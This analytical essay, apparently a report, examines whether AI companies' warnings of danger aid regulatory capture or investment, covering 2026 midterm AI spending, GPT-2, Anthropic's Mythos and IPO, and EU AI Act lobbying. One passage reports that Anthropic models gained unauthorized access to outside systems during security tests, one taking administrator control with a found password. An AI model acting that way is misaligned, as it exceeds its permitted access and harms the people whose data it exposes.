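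Public First overstated its side's success when it called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", since voters also rejected Marques. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, so a Republican who lost may have lost with or without AI money. Rouhandeh (2026) found in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, so they had more to lose from a Democratic victory.

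South Carolina offers the strongest evidence of a backlash. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and the industry's support for Graham made the nickname somewhat more convincing. Sam Altman said in October, before the votes came in, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Where the money and the warnings match

If executives warn of danger to get favorable rules, their political spending should recognizably match those warnings. The main donors asked for quite different things.

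Andreessen's political spending is consistent with his public statements. In 2023 he dismissed warnings about AI risk as cover for companies that wanted protection from competition. He now funds a network that opposes strict rules, a position he can argue for without invoking catastrophe.

Anthropic's spending also matches its public statements, but it supports stronger safeguards. Amodei warns that AI could escape control, and his company pays for a campaign for such safeguards. This is poor evidence for Ryan Calo's prediction that talk of extinction would lead to white papers and voluntary promises. It fits entry-barrier capture better. But the RAISE Act, whose author Public First supported, applies only to large developers, so a company trying to shut out startups would have little reason to spend money on its defenders. Anthropic could still gain if the law mostly required what the company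 already does.

OpenAI is the critics' strongest example. Altman, its chief executive, signed the extinction statement and has since called for slower development. Brockman, its president, helped fund the attack on an author of a safety law. It may matter that Brockman gave his own money, and two executives can disagree. But a legislator who hears Altman describe the danger may reasonably give more weight to Brockman's spending against regulation.

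Even so, Leading the Future didn't use warnings of extinction to win weaker rules. Its donors argued that America must beat China, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Wei's interviewees had heard the same argument from companies two years earlier. If fear of extinction were the industry's best tool for weakening regulation, the largest campaign for weaker regulation would have had every reason to use it.

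The safety side talked about jobs and children, as Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended, and about the environment. So during the election, a network that many people associate with fears of catastrophe drew attention to more familiar harms, which is nearly the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

Both camps' public arguments were only loosely related to the rules they wanted. Requiring large developers to publish safety plans does little for workers who lose their jobs to chatbots and nothing about electricity bills. Overriding a state's consumer-protection law has little obvious connection to the race with China. Voters persuaded by either camp's advertisements may have helped elect someone whose main effect on AI policy was on an issue the advertisements barely mentioned.

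### What the totals leave out

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports the largest total. The center, which wants tighter limits on political money, found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups, nonprofits that need not name their donors, ahead of the midterms. Named donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. Only part of the money given was spent on candidates. By White's count, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the rest paid for advertisements about issues or was still in the bank after the election.

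The $180 million also combines money from donors who wanted stronger rules with money from donors who wanted weaker ones, so it is not the amount spent on one industry agenda. Anthropic's $40 million alone would be about a fifth of the total. In New York, much of the money was spent on opposing sides. The study's broader claim, that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for", needs evidence about policies, and the new Congress has not yet made any policies.

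A donor's success rate is also a poor measure. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donor could match the first result by giving small amounts to candidates who lead in the polls. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats would inflate its success rate in the same way.

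Giving to a candidate who is certain to win can still benefit the donor. The new member of Congress may take the donor's call, and the gift may reward earlier loyalty. Election results can't be used to detect this kind of influence.

Money can also influence legislators without being spent. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill will think about what a hostile network could spend next time, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency network's power came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that its losses have reduced that fear. The same may now be true of AI money. If so, spending it in 2026 produced less influence than threatening to spend it had in 2025.

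Some of the spending is hard to trace. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's two partisan arms had each sent more than 90% of their spending through two Delaware corporations, which hid the companies that made the advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses. On the other side, at least $5.5 million that Public First Action passed to super PACs came from undisclosed donors, according to the newsletter essay *The Influence Machine*.

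Meetings are even less well documented. The Commission's senior officials must publish whom they meet, which is why a figure like 77% exists for Brussels. American lobbying reports name the chamber or agency that a lobbyist contacted, but not the official, and a dinner at the White House may not appear in them at all. Even the European records give only a subject and a list of names, so they don't show whether the official accepted or rejected the company's requests.

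### What neither camp asked for

In 2026, parts of the technology industry spent millions to defeat each other's candidates. This differs from the usual account of regulatory capture, in which an industry is opposed to the public. If either camp gets its way, the other will be able to call the result capture.

A charge of agenda-setting could still fit both camps, because opponents who disagree about a rule can share an interest in which questions come up. Leading the Future and Public First disagree about how government should supervise the companies that build advanced AI, but both assume those companies will keep building it. Neither network's main demand was a permanent ban on superintelligence, of the kind Bernie Sanders proposed, or the breakup of the largest developers, and neither campaigned on the AI Now Institute's question of whether a hospital should use AI at all.

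The two networks' silence on these subjects is weak evidence that they share a strategy. Political groups usually leave out demands they expect to fail, and Public First's donors may believe that stronger safeguards are enough. In one case, the public also set the agenda without either network's help, when voters in the midterms rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

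## Whether talk of danger attracts investment

Political spending is a small expense for the companies behind these campaigns compared with the money they raise. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action was about 0.06% of what it raised from investors in a single round in May 2026. Critics say that warnings of danger help companies raise such sums, because a product that could end the world must also be immensely powerful, which may attract investors.

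Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 10% chance of building something worth $2 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The investor would value the company at $200 billion. If a warning about the technology's dangers raises the investor's estimate of that chance to 15%, the valuation rises to $300 billion. But if the warning also persuades the investor that there is a one-in-three chance that governments will ban the product, the valuation falls back to $200 billion.

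The risk of extinction hardly affects where investors put their money, because extinction would make every other investment as worthless as the company's shares. The risk of lawsuits, bans and smaller accidents does give them a reason to invest elsewhere.

A company can boast about its product without calling it dangerous. Critics who say that talk of danger attracts investment therefore need evidence that such talk persuaded investors of something an ordinary boast would not have.

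### The story OpenAI told investors

Brian Merchant's *AI Generated Business* (2024) is the AI Now Institute's fullest account of the mechanism. It opens with Sam Altman telling an audience in the spring of 2019 that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it would. Altman said that once the company had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn investors a return.

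Merchant argues that OpenAI used the idea of AGI in place of a business plan, mostly when it needed money. OpenAI made AGI its official mission in April 2018, two months after announcing that Elon Musk was leaving and that it was looking for more funders. In February 2019 it declined to release its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to do harm. It created a profit-making arm in March, and in July it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft under a headline about "beneficial AGI". Merchant accepts that many of those involved believe in the risks but thinks their sincerity does not matter, because managers who want to cut labor costs will find an all-powerful product attractive either way.

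OpenAI's founders thought about how their story would sound. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity probably could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That November, Musk suggested writing the launch announcement to appeal to the general public, with a more technical version for recruits.

Merchant's timeline is less persuasive about investors. Merchant doesn't count how often OpenAI mentioned AGI in months when it was not raising money, and also says the term was useful to the company during scandals and when customers were losing patience. Almost any mention would fit one of these occasions. The announcement of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, ten times the size of its first, did not mention AGI. By then OpenAI had ChatGPT, which was on its way to 100 million users.

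Much of the evidence also concerns promises rather than warnings. Merchant observes that the 2019 Microsoft announcement put less emphasis on safety and more on what AGI could do for medicine, education and the climate. The economist Storm blames the AI investment boom on inflated promises of AGI and on America's fear of losing a race with China. Both accounts could be right even if no investor had heard a warning about extinction.

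### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs, which was remarkable in 2019. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because people might use the full model for fake news, impersonation, spam and abuse. The company did not mention extinction. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

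The press was less restrained, with a Wired headline describing a text generator "too dangerous to make public". Merchant judges that the episode brought OpenAI more attention than anything since its founding. In *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Lowe (2019), a McGill University researcher and former OpenAI intern, described the theory that the company had withheld the model to get this kind of coverage. Lowe pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model and, as a nonprofit, could expect publicity to bring in donations. Lowe believed the company's explanation but conceded that outsiders could not know its motives. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without evidence.

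OpenAI released larger versions in stages over the next nine months. It knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from that summer. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the next largest version's 6.72. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

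The alarm therefore looks excessive in hindsight, although the public had only the weaker versions for most of that time. OpenAI had gained a lot of publicity, and a little over five months after the announcement it had a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

### What persuaded Microsoft

Court documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show why Microsoft invested in the company. Outsiders rarely learn the reasons for a deal this large. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, read more than 200 of the documents.

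Before GPT-2, talk of powerful AI had not impressed Microsoft. TechCentral.ie reported from the trial that the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was close to a big AGI breakthrough, but that Nadella couldn't tell what research the laboratory was doing. Another executive had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of one. In early 2018 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suspected that OpenAI was training AI to beat people at a video game partly because Musk wanted to demonstrate why everyone should worry about AI. Microsoft had already declined to supply the computers for that project because they would cost too much.

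By June 2019, Microsoft's executives were worried about Google. In an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI*, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of game-playing stunts, but he took the work more seriously once the leading laboratories used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT-large, a Google language model, and Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, saying it explained "why I want us to do this".

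The formal request to Microsoft's board gave similar reasons. According to GeekWire's report of Scott's testimony, it described gaps in experience and talent, and Microsoft needed a demanding customer to show it how to build Azure, its cloud computing service. Nadella testified that he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's research on its GPT large language models was more promising than other approaches. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead.

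GPT-2 may well have helped OpenAI get the money by showing what its researchers could do, but none of the stated reasons for investing is that the model was dangerous. The record is incomplete, because most of Scott's email is redacted and the exhibits GeekWire read were selected to support Musk's case. Executives also probably would not have told their board if newspaper coverage had impressed them. The record does show that Microsoft cared about OpenAI's fame, which the GPT-2 headlines increased. A 2016 presentation expressed the hope that the partnership would give Azure a "halo effect".

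### Claude Mythos

Seven years later, Anthropic held back a model for a more serious reason. On April 7, 2026, it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in important software. The company did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organizations, so they could repair their systems first, Fortune (2026) reported. It also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model without a commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

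In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the skeptic Gary Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had co-written the GPT-2 announcement before going on to Anthropic, and he summed up their method as "scare, hype, release". In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he added that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work as Mythos under simplified conditions.

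Newport made a similar case in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, citing a security benchmark on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%. Newport called this solid incremental progress, but it also means that Mythos failed about half as often, 17% of the time instead of 33%. And a benchmark can't measure how much damage an attacker would do with the flaws the model found.

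Later events make it harder to dismiss the danger as invented. In its share offering documents, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. One model used a password it found to take administrator control and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

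People also disagree about what the restriction cost Anthropic. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that a general release could have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objected that Wiblin had not explained the figure and that Anthropic might be building excitement about an unfinished model before its share offering. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone, since it later admitted that it had underestimated how much it would need.

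Under the restriction, partners could still buy access to Mythos at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), according to Anthropic. The partners were also some of the richest potential customers in the world, so a cautious release would have looked much like an exclusive sales offer.

Anthropic's value rose quickly after it announced Mythos. Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic's "Too Dangerous to Release" Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing Strategy?* puts the company's value at $380 billion at the time of the announcement. Investors valued it at about $965 billion in late May, when it raised $65 billion. The European AI & Society Fund was referring to this rise when it connected the company's warnings to its valuation.

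But revenue rose just as quickly. Anthropic reportedly took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $19 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment site Augment. By May the annual rate had passed $47 billion, according to longform.social. Both valuations were about 20 times annual revenue. The comparison is rough, since sales were growing throughout the first quarter and investors had set the earlier valuation before the Mythos announcement. Still, it shows no obvious rise in value beyond revenue growth to attribute to the warning, unless the warning also brought in customers for Anthropic's other models.

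### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its offering documents on June 1, 2026, and made the prospectus public on October 26, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares were priced at $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offering price, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

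Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also builds AI, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

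In their letter to shareholders, the founders came close to the mechanism critics describe when they wrote of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." But companies list every risk they can think of because shareholders may sue over one they left out, so the length of Anthropic's risk section doesn't show that it was advertising. According to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic's section was 69,800 words long and Meta's was 15,600, but that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, was 50,400.

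In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic had played down the danger. The prospectus mentions existential risk briefly, and the company tries to sound as normal as possible. If executives believed that fear of extinction sold shares, they would have had good reason to emphasize it there. A newsletter, The State of AI, had observed in September that Anthropic could for years discuss existential risk with little consequence, to stand out from competitors, until it had to do so in a legal document.

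Professional analysts also treated the danger mainly as a cost. An analyst asked about rogue AI in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* listed lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security spending and lost trust among business customers, although he also called safety central to the company's brand. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic on factors such as its reliance on particular vendors and who would control the company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is legally required to balance their interests against the public's. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the company admitted in an early version of its prospectus that returns on its safety spending were uncertain.

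The first-day rise in the share price is weak evidence of whether talk of danger attracts investment. Shares often rise after an offering because the banks set the price low enough to be sure of selling them all, and buyers that day were responding to everything they knew about the company.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

A company can also lose business by taking a safety position. Anthropic would not give the American military permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. A divided appeals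 court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts a similar problem if OpenAI releases a more powerful product first and analysts decide Anthropic is too safe.

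This is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to take safety positions that could hurt its business. It is weaker evidence about what attracts investors. The company's valuation more than doubled in the months after the designation, so investors either didn't mind the dispute or cared more about revenue. Some may even have admired the refusal, since customers who worry about a supplier's conduct have reason to trust one that has turned down a government. The dispute also concerned surveillance and weapons, not extinction, so a person could support Anthropic's position without believing its more extreme warnings.

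### Money without warnings

Companies and investors who dismiss the danger have done well too. Marc Andreessen's firm joined a $300 million investment in OpenAI in April 2023, two months before he published his essay mocking warnings about AI. His firm later backed a $415 million round for Mistral, a French company that publishes its models. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of these companies, rose in market value from $418 billion in 2022 to more than $3 trillion in 2024.

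Comparisons among the largest AI developers are less helpful because so many of their leaders have issued warnings. SpaceX's June 2026 offering had a much shorter list of risks and raised $75 billion, but Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. According to the Generative AI Newsletter, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion shortly before the Mythos announcement, but Altman had signed the extinction statement.

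Merchant cites OECD figures showing that venture capital for generative AI rose from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $17.8 billion in 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in 2023, but that was also ChatGPT's first full year, so the timing doesn't show whether the warnings or ChatGPT attracted the investment.

Regulators have pursued companies that exaggerate their AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a combined $400,000 for overstating how they used AI. Such cases show that regulators think AI claims can mislead investors, but not whether calling a product dangerous has the same effect.

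### Separating danger from power

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a warning on investment. An experiment could do so by giving professional investors descriptions of an AI company that are identical except for a randomly assigned claim about its product. One group would read that the product is extremely capable, another that it is extremely capable and could cause a catastrophe, and a third would read neither claim. If the second group offered more money than the first, the mention of danger would be attracting investment. If both offered equally more than the third, the claim of capability would be attracting it, and the warning would add nothing. The researchers should also ask the investors to estimate the company's revenue and the chance of a ban, to see whether a warning raises both estimates.

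Anthropic's shares now allow a second test. While the company was private, investors priced it only every few months, too seldom to connect a change to a particular speech. Researchers can now compare its share price with those of similar companies in the hours after a warning, though they would have to exclude warnings that arrive with a new model or financial results. The resignation of a safety researcher would be a better case, because the company doesn't choose the date.

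However, markets react only to news, and Amodei has warned about AI so often that another speech may not move the price. Revenue figures evidently can move it. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that Anthropic's expected value fell about 4% when traders learned that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Revenue had grown 45% from the previous quarter, which was a slowdown for Anthropic.

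## From warnings to law: the EU AI Act and the American state laws

Legislatures usually write several drafts before passing a law, so anyone who has the drafts and the companies' letters can compare what a company said about danger, what it asked for, and which clauses changed afterward. In both Europe and the United States, companies got weaker rules than legislators first proposed, but seldom argued for them by warning of catastrophe.

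### Altman's two requests

On May 16, 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. According to a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that someone might use AI "to kill all of us" and to name the rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape.

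A license is the classic entry barrier, and the subject of capture came up at the hearing. Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, not on startups or open-source projects. Gary Marcus, another witness, immediately warned of regulatory capture through rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they supervise, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

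A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that in September 2022 OpenAI had privately sent European officials a seven-page paper on the AI Act, which the EU was then drafting. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems should not count as "high-risk", a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and asked legislators to scrap an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work.

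Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with regulation there, though he soon withdrew the threat. The Nation asked why he would make it if AI was really so dangerous. But his two requests don't contradict each other. He told the senators that he wanted licenses for future systems approaching human-level intelligence, not for existing models, while the European label would have covered products OpenAI was already selling. A company can consistently ask for strict rules later and light rules now, which is what critics such as Myers West accuse it of doing.

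The European paper also predates ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, so those warnings can't explain its success. In its June 2023 version, Parliament did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. "They got what they asked for," a campaigner at European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same shift in responsibility, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's paper contributed. Parliament also added a shorter list of duties for powerful models, a category OpenAI said it supported.

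Congress never created the licensing agency. Altman next testified in May 2025, at a hearing about beating China. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI. He had also mentioned that danger in 2023, but after proposing the license.

### The fight over foundation models

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. Software that screens job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. This worked badly for foundation models because other companies can adapt the same large model for many purposes, such as screening applicants or writing jokes.

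The largest developers wanted the law to cover the businesses that apply such models, not the companies that build them. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes obtained for *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. An IBM executive sitting beside Altman asked the Senate for much the same thing. Members of the European Parliament reported 67 meetings about AI in March 2023, when their negotiators were proposing to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Two-thirds of the members' AI meetings that year were with industry.

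Parliament rejected the high-risk label but voted in June 2023 to make every foundation-model provider examine foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The developers then lobbied the national governments and the Commission, which had to agree on a final text with Parliament. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts. Google and Microsoft opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page table showing its own wording for dozens of provisions beside each institution's version.

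In October the negotiators considered a separate category for "very capable" models that perhaps nobody fully understood, which outside auditors would check regularly. This was the closest the negotiations came to the concerns behind the extinction statement, and Google asked governments to reject it. In a paper dated October 13, four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft accepted the idea and argued that the law should cover only the most capable models.

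Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) attributes the decisive lobbying to two much smaller companies, Mistral of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In 2022, while in office, O had said that Europe needed more AI regulation even if that made its rules different from America's. After joining Mistral, he wrote that the planned rules would effectively ban European language models. France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby former government colleagues. His Mistral shares reportedly earned €23 million.

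Representatives of Mistral and another startup, Dust, also dined with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterward that "the highest instance of the state" had announced a policy based on something he had said the week before. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries in six months. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any binding regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out.

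After 36 hours of talks in December, the two sides agreed on transparency and copyright duties for general-purpose models. Only developers of models above a threshold of computing power would have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed to the industry's attempts to raise that threshold and widen an exemption for open-source models. Mistral's chief executive called the final law "perfectly manageable for us."

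This history is good evidence of corrosive capture, at least for the part of the definition about influence. Companies asked for fewer duties, gained unusual access to the governments that could reduce them, and got much of what they wanted. The history doesn't fit entry-barrier capture well, because two of the main beneficiaries were challengers. Corporate Europe Observatory suspects that Mistral did the "dirty work" of the American giants and notes that Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral two months after the deal. The timing is suspicious, but Mistral would have had the same reasons to oppose the rules without any ties to Microsoft.

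France and Germany also had motives of their own. A German economics ministry memo from April 2023 recommended making the ministry more "visible" in AI, and both governments hoped for a European rival to OpenAI, so they would have needed little persuading by the startups. The startups argued that regulation might end European AI, and neither appears to have told governments that AI might end humanity.

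### The Code of Practice

The AI Act left many details to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows developers of general-purpose models how to comply. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and almost 400 organizations took part. But the companies that build the models had their own workshops with the chairs, and American firms made up nearly half of those reportedly invited. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that other participants could not unmute themselves in the larger meetings; they submitted questions beforehand and reacted with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them to expect minor changes.

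The most revealing change would have let developers decide whether to check a model for discrimination, while still requiring them to check whether it might escape its operators. The second draft divided risks into those that developers had to check for and those they could merely consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional list, and the third draft, in March 2025, moved it. According to Tech Policy Press, that left only four mandatory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

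The third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice is the best documentary evidence for the claim that attention to catastrophe pushes out present harms. But Google and Microsoft complained that the Code went beyond the AI Act and would undermine innovation, not that extinction mattered more. The chairs seem to have reasoned that systemic risks had to arise from a model's unusually powerful capabilities, whereas even a weak model can discriminate. That reading of the Act is coherent but probably too narrow. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's own definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and that its preamble mentions bias and discrimination.

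The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated or copied from the same source, perhaps a trade association. Showing that the chairs obeyed them would require the chairs' notes or other participants' comments on the same clause.

The industry fought hardest over another present concern, copyright. A nonprofit representative who followed the drafting said companies had resisted outside evaluation too, but "it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft replaced a duty to investigate the copyright status of other people's datasets with a requirement to make "reasonable efforts" to find it out. This supports Amba Kak's suspicion that companies fear regulation of what they do today more than regulation aimed at future catastrophes.

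The companies had bargaining power because they could refuse to sign, and a voluntary code without the leading developers would have been an embarrassment. Several governments also put pressure on the drafters. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the American mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) describes a new political climate in which the Commission wanted to cut red tape and make Europe a leader in AI. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had urged the EU in 2024 to close its innovation gap.

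In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few American companies privileged access to the final stage of drafting. The Commission published the Code on July 10, about two months late. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code creates no new legal obligations. The final version kept the four named risks and told developers to consider others, including risks to fundamental rights. In *AI Act* (2025), the trade association CCIA Europe still called the Code a disproportionate burden.

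OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright, so at least one company found the rules on catastrophic risk easier to accept than the rules about its training data.

### Technical standards and the 2026 delay

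The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover the harms that AI Now talks about most, such as biased hiring software, but they are vague. The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but doesn't specify how much bias that allows. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law, so whoever writes the standards decides much of what the law means in practice.

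Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found 143 people who said online that they worked on the European committee writing these standards. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 people came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives were European. The committee doesn't publish its membership, so the sample omits anyone who didn't mention the work online, and consultants may have more reason to mention it than trade unionists do.

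Numbers matter because the committee works by consensus. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points, and said it turned out that "they all have the same line manager." Another said that drafting often begins with a blank page and an invitation to contribute, so companies that already have an internal policy can set the terms. The Commission replied that standards need industry's technical knowledge, and that civil society had more seats on this committee than on those for other safety laws.

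In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, giving the late standards as a reason. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. It moved the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies with many seats on the standards committee benefited from its slow progress, but nobody has shown that they slowed it deliberately. Turning a fundamental right into a technical specification is hard even for people who want to finish.

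On January 14, 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a report comparing the Omnibus with the industry's lobbying messages, according to Agence Europe's *Two European NGOs denounce stranglehold of US giants behind digital simplification ‘omnibus’*. The report found many matches. It also counted 38 meetings between Meta and members of the European Parliament's far-right groups since the 2024 elections, compared with one in the previous five-year term, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. The Centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the allegations, but none did.

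Matching texts are weak evidence of corporate influence when the Commission had already adopted competitiveness as its own goal. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* argues that technology companies created that goal by framing Europe's choice as innovation or decline. The companies certainly promoted this framing, but Draghi and European manufacturers had their own reasons to worry about slow growth.

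The Omnibus clearly weakened rules in the way the industry wanted, at least for a time. The delay helped small companies as well as large ones, and it left job applicants and borrowers without the protection for more than a year. But the Omnibus also banned apps that create fake nude images, a present harm, and the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect in December. The Omnibus left the duties on the most capable models in place.

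The AI Act's provisions on catastrophic risk stayed in place, while those on hiring and credit were delayed. This is consistent with the critics' claim about priorities, but the stated reasons for the delay were missing standards and the cost to business, not a view that extinction risk should come first.

### California's first attempt and its second

The American laws focused on catastrophic risks from the start. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent "critical harms" such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement.

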